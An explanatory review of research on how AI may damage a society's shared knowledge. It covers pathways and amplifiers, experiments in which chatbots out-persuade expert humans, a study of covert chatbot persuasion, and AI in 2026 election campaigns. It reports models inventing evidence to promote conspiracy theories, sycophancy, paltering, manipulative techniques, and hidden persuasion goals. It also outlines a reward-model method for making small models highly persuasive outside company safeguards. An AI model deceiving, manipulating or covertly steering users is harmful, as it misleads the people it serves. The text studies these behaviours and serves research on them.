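# How AI capabilities could damage a society's knowledge: the pathways, what amplifies them, and how they interact

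## What is an epistemic harm to a society, and what are pathways and amplifiers?

An epistemic harm to a society is lasting damage to its shared ability to form accurate beliefs, check claims and reason together. "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and how people acquire it. Researchers have begun to study the role of artificial intelligence (AI) in such harm because people increasingly use AI to write, find and interpret information. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, based on humanity's collective capacity to believe accurately, reason well and keep its "information environment" healthy.

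The ability is shared because no individual has the time, mental capacity or means to master every subject, and everyone depends on the testimony and expertise of others. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes this point from the philosopher John Hardwig. A patient who takes a new drug relies on the scientists who ran the trials, the regulator who read the results and the doctor who kept up with both, and may not notice if any of them fails.

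### A false belief and a damaged capacity

Someone who believes that a spice cures diabetes may be seriously harmed by that false belief, but the society around them may still be in good order. The error can be discovered if the believer can ask a doctor, the doctor can find genuine trials, and the believer has reason to trust the answer. Epistemic harm to the society begins when those steps stop working.

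A society can therefore hold false beliefs and still be able to correct them. Doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and diet for decades, but medical researchers were still able to discover the mistake, and eventually did. A population could also hold mostly true beliefs that it copied from a source that nobody can check any more. If that source started making errors, the population would copy those too.

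This kind of harm does not require a falsehood. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes a government agency that invites public comments and verifies each sender's identity. Officials have long treated a coherent, well-argued letter as a rough sign that its writer knows the subject and cares about it. When many people start using AI to draft their letters, that sign stops working, and the agency misreads the public even though every letter is legitimate.

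Argument is another shared tool that could lose its value. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a peer-reviewed philosophy paper, starts from the premises that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes and that such systems may well not be reliably truthful. If both are true, being convinced by an argument would be only weak evidence that its conclusion is true. Even people whose beliefs happened to be correct would suffer this loss. This consequence depends on the first premise, which is a forecast.

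Counting false or machine-made items is therefore not enough to measure epistemic harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilisational risks, argues that the quantity of synthetic content is a poor gauge of harm and that an assessment should look at the effect on coordination and response. In a pandemic, for example, assessors would check whether people still receive and believe emergency advice.

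### The end states people fear

Writers on the subject usually have one of four outcomes in mind. The first is that a society can no longer agree on basic facts. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) describes an early version in which many groups use powerful persuasion tools to promote many different ideas, and the world splinters into "epistemic communities" with little dialogue between them. The second is dependence on a few sources, so that an error or bias in one spreads to nearly everyone. The third is general distrust, in which people doubt reliable and unreliable sources alike. The fourth is resignation, in which people conclude that trying to find out what is true is hopeless and give up.

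Some of these outcomes involve too much trust, such as people accepting whatever one AI system tells them, and others involve too little, such as people dismissing genuine evidence. A study that finds rising trust in chatbots would support the fear of too much trust and count somewhat against the fear of too little. The term "epistemic collapse" hides this difference and makes it easy to read any change as confirmation.

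### From capability to harm

Two kinds of technology are central to the feared scenarios. One is the large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train an LLM on large amounts of text so that it can produce and respond to language. Marchal and colleagues explain that during this stage the model stores a great deal of information about the world in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and that users can later retrieve this information by asking questions.

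Developers then shape the model's behavior through a further stage called post-training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from techniques that developers use after the initial training. Post-training matters for knowledge because raters can prefer an answer for being pleasant or cautious as well as for being right.

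Social media feeds depend on recommender systems, which select the posts, videos or articles each person sees and the order they appear in. These systems commonly rank items by measures of attention, such as clicks, viewing time and how fast a post spreads. A false post can score as well as an accurate one on all of these measures.

A capability such as fluent writing can damage a society's knowledge only through a pathway, an intermediate process that connects the capability to the harm. An amplifier is a condition that strengthens a pathway but does not produce the harm alone.

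Suppose a company sells a herbal tea and wants people to believe that it reverses kidney disease. An employee asks an LLM for a hundred articles making the claim, each in a different style. A recommender system shows some of them to people with kidney disease, who click on them more often than other people do, so the system shows the articles to more people. One reader asks a chatbot about the tea. The question is worded hopefully, the chatbot gives an encouraging answer to match, and the reader looks no further. A health journalist who might have investigated the claim is busy with forty others that week.

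The capability here is writing fluent medical prose at little cost. The pathways are persuasion, the mass production of content and the loss of checking. Click-based ranking and the chatbot's tendency to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy, are amplifiers. The ranking would do little damage to medical knowledge if every article in the feed were accurate.

So far in this example, a patient has been deceived, or perhaps thousands have, but the society has not suffered an epistemic harm. That would require patients to be deceived about so many claims, for so long, that they could no longer tell where to find sound medical information, or that doctors and journalists gave up correcting errors. Many accounts of the danger cover this last step only briefly, although it is the hardest to establish.

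Parts of the chain have already occurred. Bixonimania, a disease that someone apparently made up, first appeared in preprints (papers posted online before peer review) under the name of a researcher who did not exist. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific discovery, reports that several AI systems then repeated the false claim, including Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT, and that human researchers who relied on AI output did too, although checking claims is part of their job. People eventually discovered the fabrication, so correction still worked, though late.

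Earlier work has also separated pathways from amplifiers. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mechanisms of hidden influence in AI development, the social dynamics that amplify them and the consequences that may follow. EA Crux Project sorts the subject into outcomes, pathways and amplifiers in its online reference page *Epistemic Harms*, reasoning that weakening one pathway or amplifier can prevent several outcomes at once.

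Whether something counts as a pathway or an amplifier is a matter of judgement in borderline cases such as sycophancy. EA Crux Project lists sycophancy as an amplifier. Yang and colleagues place it under persuasion and manipulation, as an unintended harm. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say it contributes to a separate failure mode, in which people's existing beliefs harden. All three can be right, since a flattering answer can strengthen a false belief that came from elsewhere or introduce a new one.

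### Two frameworks from 2026

Yang and colleagues, a group of thirty authors, name three main mechanisms by which AI could cause a systemic decline in knowledge and reasoning.

The first mechanism is persuasion and manipulation. People can misuse AI to manipulate markets or politics, incite crime or radicalisation, or escalate conflicts. AI systems can also cause unintended harm, such as the effects of sycophancy on mental health. The second mechanism is cognitive offloading, which means passing mental work to an outside aid. People have always done this with notebooks and calculators, but Yang and colleagues argue that AI allows a qualitatively different kind of offloading, which risks eroding mental abilities. Their third mechanism is feedback loops, both between people and AI systems and among AI systems, that narrow the range of ideas both draw on. They think these loops already make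 ideas more alike and might later fragment societies.

They add that the mechanisms probably amplify one another. This is an argument that decline is a risk, not a prediction that it will happen. They also think AI could be an "unprecedented lever" for improving how people reason, though they do not expect this to happen by default.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues start from institutions instead. They describe government as a loop in which citizens send demands and information to institutions, institutions turn these into decisions, and the decisions return to the public in a form people can understand and contest. AI can weaken this loop at several points, and they describe seven failure modes. They also ask how each one relates to alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend.

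| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Relation to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Many people rely on a few similar models, and the range of arguments in public debate narrows | Current alignment methods cause it |
| Belief reinforcement | Personalised assistants harden the views each user already holds | Current alignment methods cause it |
| Congested bureaucracy | Plausible submissions swamp the offices that must process them | Independent of alignment |
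| Epistemic flood | Plausible content arrives faster than people can verify and correct it | Independent of alignment |
| Unauditable authority | Citizens and regulators cannot reconstruct how an AI system reached a decision | Weaknesses that alignment research could reduce make it worse |
| Normative centralisation | Governments that buy a model import its developer's values | Current alignment methods cause it |
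| Power concentration | Institutions depend less on citizens and more on those who control AI | Independent of alignment |

Making a model better behaved reduces the danger from some failure modes only slightly. A model that refuses to imitate a president's voice prevents one kind of fraud, but the refusal does not reduce the large volume of permissible text that people still have to read and verify.

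In other cases the harm comes from a model behaving as intended. Post-training steers a model away from answers that score badly on helpfulness or safety, and the paper argues that this also narrows the range of ideas the model will express. Normative centralisation arises when a model does exactly what its developer specified but the government using it has different values. The paper accepts that alignment research could soften such effects, but expects trade-offs, since training for more varied output may make a model somewhat less consistent or safe.

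They state that all seven failure modes are already visible to varying degrees, but seeing an instance of a process does not mean an institution has been damaged. They also set out three conditions that would have to hold before belief reinforcement became a problem for society: AI assistants would have to replace or supplement sources that used to expose people to disagreement, long-term memory and personalisation would have to spread widely, and companies would have to gain more from keeping users than from correcting them. Anyone can check whether these conditions hold, which makes them more useful than a general warning.

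Both frameworks attribute the harm to the combined effect of many interactions, most of them harmless individually. Both include the narrowing of ideas and the effects of sycophancy. Both papers also warn that a society with weakened institutions would be worse at handling other dangers, including those from AI. Their agreement is not fully independent, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is an author of both. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*.

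Each account covers most of what the other omits. Yang and colleagues' three mechanisms don't separately cover the gap between how easy content is to produce and how hard it is to check, or public offices that can no longer cope with what they receive. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cover both, but they don't treat the decline of individual skill as a failure mode of its own. Reduced mental effort appears in their draft mainly as a step toward homogenisation, where users do less to question a model's framing. They also don't treat loops among AI systems as a separate danger. Some of this follows from their subject, democratic government, since power concentration and normative centralisation concern who decides at least as much as what a society can know.

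### Three levels of evidence

Neither list shows how strong these processes are. Evidence of their strength comes at three levels. An experiment can show that an AI system has a capability, for instance that its articles about the herbal tea convince volunteers paid to read them. A field study can show an effect in ordinary life, such as patients changing their treatment after coming across the articles on their own. A measurement across a society can show that people have become worse at telling sound medical advice from unsound, and that AI is the reason. A finding at one level does not establish the next. For example, articles that convince volunteers may have less effect in ordinary life, where people may never see them, may scroll past them or may ask a pharmacist.

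Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, draw a related distinction between three layers of study (the system, the person using it, and the society), using misinformation as their example. Testing a model alone can show that it produces false statements. Whether anyone is misled depends on who uses it and how, for example whether a label marks the content as synthetic. Harm to public knowledge also depends on social norms and on institutions that supply authoritative information or check facts. An experiment on persuasion would belong to the middle layer, but it is only evidence of a capability until someone finds the same effect outside the experiment.

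Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI they knew of up to October 2023. Most tested models in isolation, and few studied human interaction or wider social effects. The imbalance arises because many things change in a society at once and researchers often cannot observe an effect until a system is in wide use. Weidinger and colleagues also point out that a harm may be too small to detect in individual users and still matter across a population. It is therefore hard to infer safety from the absence of a measured effect on society, or social damage from a striking laboratory result.

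Governments have to act in the meantime, and Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave a society exposed. They find that even for well-documented harms, such as the use of AI-generated material in scams and blackmail, there is still limited systematic data on how common and how severe the harms are.

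## How persuasive is conversational AI, and why?

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with someone who argues for it. A control group talks about something else. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers after the conversation, in percentage points (pp). An effect of 10 pp could mean that a few people changed their minds completely or that everyone moved a tenth of the scale.

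By this measure, the leading AI models of late 2025 and early 2026 were better than expert humans at persuading people in written conversation. The main evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

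### AI against expert humans

In the first three experiments, participants exchanged text messages about a UK policy proposal with either an AI model or a human, without being told which. The researchers tried to give the humans a good chance. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They voted on which proposals to use and had about eight hours of paid research time. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically each held around 10,000 conversations with the public.

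| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a layperson or debater, depending on the group. No layperson or debater had an estimated effect above the AI average.

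During eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 percentage points (pp), which could be chance. When the researchers compared debaters only with the AI models in the same experiment, the gap was 6.0 pp before coaching and 4.1 pp after.

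People can move a slider without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence.

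Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. The human persuaders were strangers to the participants, so a friend or a family doctor might do better against an AI than a debating champion did.

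### Slowing the AI down

An AI model might win these contests because its arguments are better or because it makes more of them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues separated the two explanations by limiting how much the AI could write.

Elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI models wrote about 294 words in less than a second. The researchers then made a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote human-length messages.

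The delay was easy to impose, but models that receive an instruction to write a certain number of words often miss it. The researchers therefore changed the instruction each day, using the formula

target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already complete. Suppose the goal is 50 words and the first half of the conversations averaged 60. The formula gives (50 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 40 words for the second half, which brings the overall average to 50. In the experiment the slowed AI ended up averaging 55 words per message.

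Once the AI was slowed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 pp, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed AI was also 4.2 pp less persuasive than the AI without limits. Participants were randomly assigned to one version or the other, so the limits must have caused that loss.

The test changed length and speed together, so it can't show which matters more. It also matched the length of individual messages rather than whole conversations. Participants stayed for 6.4 turns with the slowed AI and 4.7 with the coached debaters, so the AI still wrote somewhat more in total. Even so, the result suggests that the AI's arguments were about as good as the coached debaters' at equal length, and that its lead came from writing more.

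The researchers think the volume matters because it carries more facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed AI. Participants rated the slowed AI lower mainly on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This correlation between group averages is weaker evidence than the slowing experiment because no one varied the number of claims while holding everything else fixed.

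### What makes one model more persuasive than another?

The explanation based on the number of claims, or "information density", came from an earlier study by an overlapping team. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political positions, and compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

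| Change | Gain (pp) | Effect without the change (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training (predicted) | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Newer post-training by the developer, same model size (GPT-4o) | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Post-training for persuasion (open-source models) | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 8.5 |

The persuasion post-training method that worked used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a given reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made a small open-source model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a highly persuasive chatbot without going through a large company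 or its safeguards. The same method raised the persuasive effect of commercial models, which were already more persuasive, by only about 0.6 percentage points.

Personalisation mattered much less than many people had feared. The researchers gave models a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age and party affiliation, but no version increased persuasion by more than 1 percentage point. They also tested eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and moral reframing (presenting an argument in terms of the listener's own values). Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, and moral reframing did worse than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

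The team checked 466,769 of the models' claims, using an LLM with web search whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but accuracy tended to be lower where persuasion was higher. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinion by 15.9 pp on average, and by 26.1 pp among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

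The false claims were probably a side effect. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that the false claims may appear because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of reliable ones and starts using weaker material.

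Another experiment complicates the explanation based on volume. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. They removed one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect survived when participants knew that the AI wanted to change their minds, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when a single message replaced the conversation. It also survived when the AI's replies were about half as long. Only telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments weakened the effect substantially.

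The result for short replies is compatible with the slowing experiment, although the two seem to conflict. Costello, Pennycook and Rand planned their sample to detect a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a reduction of roughly 30%, which is what the limits in the slowing experiment produced. Those limits were also much tighter, cutting the length of replies by about four fifths. The subject may matter too, because belief in a conspiracy theory can rest on a few specific pieces of evidence, which a short message can answer, while a view on tax policy usually has broader support. Both experiments support the view that facts matter, but neither shows how many are enough.

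### Can AI promote false beliefs as well as it corrects them?

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories false. Each participant then talked with an AI that argued either for or against the theory. In three of the four studies, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence.

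The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. The model raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the two effects was small enough to be due to chance. The standard version of GPT-4o, with safeguards, had similar effects (11.9 and 12.9 points) and complied in 97% of the conversations where it was told to promote the theory.

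Arguing for the truth did produce large changes more often. In the first study, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

A similar pattern appears with questions that have a known answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had AI assistants argue for one of two answers to questions about science, logic and probability. Arguing for the correct answer made an assistant more persuasive only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation soon stopped trusting an assistant that was always wrong, and it persuaded them 21% of the time. It persuaded participants who didn't get this feedback 48% of the time.

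#### Corrections and the accuracy rule

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ended every conversation that promoted a theory with a correction. Participants learned that the AI might have lied to them, and then a second AI rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The new beliefs were therefore easy to reverse, but the conditions were unusually good because the correction came within minutes and dealt with exactly what the person had just read. Someone who reads the same claims at home may never see a rebuttal.

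In the third study, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of its pro-conspiracy claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Arguing for a conspiracy theory now raised belief in it by only 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered belief by 11.0 points.

Part of this change occurred because the model did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began listing accurate facts. But even when the model did promote the theory, the rule reduced the effect to 64% of its previous size.

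The remaining persuasion relied on mostly true statements. Researchers use the term "paltering" for misleading people by saying true things. For example, a model could correctly state that a government once ran secret medical experiments and leave the reader to conclude that it is running one now. A fact-checker who examined each sentence separately would find no errors.

The fourth study allowed four newer models to invent evidence. When told to argue for a conspiracy theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in it by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. With GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.0 points because the model usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. Developers can evidently build models that resist this kind of misuse, but in early 2026 three of the four leading models tested did not.

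#### What people would share

Participants in the fourth study also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. Among those who heard arguments against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2 percentage points.

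Arguments for the theory had much less influence on posting. The proportion of people who would share a supportive post rose by 8.8 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.5 points with Grok 4, but both increases could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro produced no detectable change.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues think people may be more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, false beliefs from AI conversations would spread more slowly than corrections. But nobody in the study posted anything, and a private belief can still affect how someone votes or whether they accept a vaccine.

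### When is persuasion a harm?

Changing someone's mind is not in itself harmful. Bengio and colleagues report that experts often distinguish rational persuasion, which uses honest, rational arguments so that people endorse their new beliefs, from manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness or understanding.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. "Process harm" comes from the attempt to get around a person's reasoning, and occurs even if the attempt fails. "Outcome harm" occurs when the attempt succeeds and leaves the person with a belief or decision against their interests.

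A team at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked to a version instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a version that had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% of the second's, but the two versions were about equally persuasive. In conversations about health and finance, the first version did better on some measures. Manipulation therefore sometimes helps, but an AI can persuade people without much of it.

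Persuasion with facts is harder to classify. In its favour, a person who hears 37 relevant and true claims has learned something and may have good reason to change their mind. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggest that humans might correct conspiracy beliefs just as effectively if they could supply comparable evidence. Such an exchange does not damage a society's ability to find out what is true.

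Whether listeners are reasoning depends on why making many claims persuades them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Both would count as rational persuasion. But people may also treat the number of claims as a sign that the case must be strong, in which case even an honest persuader could change minds without anyone weighing the evidence. Their study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

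The study's evidence on this question is mixed. Participants showed little ability to notice errors. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. But psychologists expect opinions formed without much thought to fade quickly, and the AI's effects lasted at least as well as those of the slower human persuaders.

True claims can also mislead through selection, as the accuracy experiment showed. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* had argued that persuasive but unreliable AI would make being convinced a poor guide to the truth. The conspiracy experiments give that concern some support even at AI's current level of persuasiveness. When the model could invent evidence, it moved people about equally far toward a false theory and away from one, so its success in convincing someone was little evidence of which side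 was right. Under the accuracy rule, arguments against the theories were more than twice as effective as arguments for them, so being convinced would be some evidence of the truth, provided the listener knew the rule was in force.

Conversational AI could damage a society's knowledge even if every claim it made were true. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, worries that a few powerful actors could come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people draw on when discussing moral and political issues. This could happen even if AI argued no better than people, because one organisation could use it to supply far more arguments than its opponents. Cheap AI could also have the opposite effect, helping small charities and local campaigners compete with richer rivals. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues consider both outcomes possible. They add that equal access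 would not entirely remove the problem, because the companies that build the models can decide which positions those models will argue for.

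## Why has this persuasive skill not produced visible mass persuasion?

Researchers who measure persuasion in experiments usually pay people to have the conversation. A political campaign has to find people who will talk to its chatbot for nothing, the change has to last until they vote, and opponents may be running a chatbot too. A simple formula combines these steps:

people changed = N × e × s × d × (1 − c)

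N is the number of people the campaign contacts, e is the share of them who engage, s is the net share of engaged people whose answer changes, d is the fraction of the change that lasts, and c is the fraction that opposing messages undo. Because the factors multiply, one very small factor keeps the total small. If only 2% of people engage, making a chatbot twice as persuasive does not change the answers of the other 98%. The experiments in which AI beat debating champions measured s and were designed so that e was close to 1.

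### A chatbot with a hidden aim

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot with features common in commercial ones, such as web search and voice, and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to try it. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, despite an offer of payment.

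After a four-week settling-in period, 3,160 participants entered the experiment. Its topic was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money.

For eight weeks, 1,422 participants used a version of the chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of UBI. It was told to do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the topic came up naturally. Another 1,106 used the ordinary version. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, then had one conversation in the final survey with an AI that openly argued against their view.

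| Change toward the side the AI argued | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to UBI (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Attitude to UBI (points on a five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Answer on a $1,500 monthly payment (pp) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that answer (pp) | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

Measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers are spread, the overt conversation was about ten times as effective as the stealth instruction. The stealth effect on attitudes was barely distinguishable from zero, and the change of 1 percentage point could not be distinguished from zero.

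The effect was weak partly because UBI rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested economic topics to every participant's version, and the share rose to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. It would have had fewer chances to persuade people about more heated subjects, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%. The researchers also paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, so ordinary use might give a chatbot even fewer chances.

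Rarity only partly explains the small effect. The secret instruction increased the share of people who received its argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives an estimated effect of only 0.068 standard deviations on people who received the argument because of the instruction. The mentions were also short. Sentences about UBI totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 per overt conversation. Their small effect fits the earlier finding that AI persuades mainly by supplying many facts.

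The comparison also favours the overt conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while a stealth mention could have been weeks old by the final survey. Among participants whose conversations offered an opening to raise UBI within a day of that survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the overt effect. Part of the gap may therefore be due to the stealth effect fading over time, although this analysis cannot establish cause.

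Velez and colleagues planned to measure how long both effects lasted, but cancelled the follow-up survey because the stealth effect was so small. They did measure persistence in a side experiment, where they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version that presented social media favourably moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

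#### The risk of being noticed

The stealth group was slightly more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Each difference was between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations. But the group trusted the chatbot about as much as other participants did and showed no detectable drop in use during the eight weeks. A company might therefore get away with a restrained instruction for some time.

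A stronger campaign would be harder to hide. Participants rated the overt conversation 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a neutral chat. Velez and colleagues also point out that independent auditors could detect a covert campaign by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

According to Deck (2026), political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 US midterm elections, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 elections. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

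The true total is probably higher. The Wesleyan Media Project's researchers find AI ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI-made images, and they describe their count as an undercount (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Searching for disclaimers is of limited help because more than 70% of AI campaign videos had none, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

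The spending brought no obvious advantage. Republicans lost heavily, and Republican strategists said that campaigns are still learning how to use the technology (Javaid 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* points to growing evidence that some AI ads may have hurt the candidates they were meant to help, and to Americans' general distrust of AI.

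These ads are a poor test of the laboratory findings, though, because AI only helped make the videos and viewers could not argue with it. In the large British study of political persuasion, conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than single written messages, as Simon (2026) notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*.

#### Campaigning by text message

Some campaigns did use AI to converse with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that work from campaign-approved material, hold thousands of text conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used AI this way although he called himself "personally pretty against AI".

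Few voters wanted to talk. According to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

Other figures are higher. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at an AI texting firm says that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also says that 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one per hundred texts. Before a state Supreme Court election in Wisconsin, a group called Defend Our Courts used a chatbot that reached thousands of voters, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Wisconsin voters conversed with an AI chatbot*. None of these figures measure how many people changed their minds.

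### A worked example

If a campaign texts 1,000,000 people and gets the lower response rate, about 17,000 reply, and between 1,700 and 3,400 of them stay. If the conversation works as well as the overt one about UBI, it changes the answers of 21% of those who stay. That is about 360 to 710 people, or at most 0.07% of those contacted.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Futurism's *Based Voters* reports on an experiment with rival chatbots before the 2024 US presidential election, in which a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris persuaded one in 21 participants to change their vote, and one supporting Donald Trump persuaded one in 35. The table uses these rates as an alternative, then applies two measured rates of fading to the original example.

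| Assumptions | People changed per million texted |
|---|---|
| 1.7% reply, 10% to 20% of those stay, 21 pp effect | 360–710 |
| Same, but 5% to 10% reply | 1,050–4,200 |
| 1.7% reply, but the conversation changes only 1 in 35 to 1 in 21 votes | 50–160 |
| First row after three weeks, fading as in the social media experiment | 210–430 |
| First row after five to ten months, fading as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments | 50–110 |

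The calculation leaves out several things:

- Between 13,600 and 15,300 people reply but soon leave. A short exchange probably moves each of them only a little, but they far outnumber those who stay.
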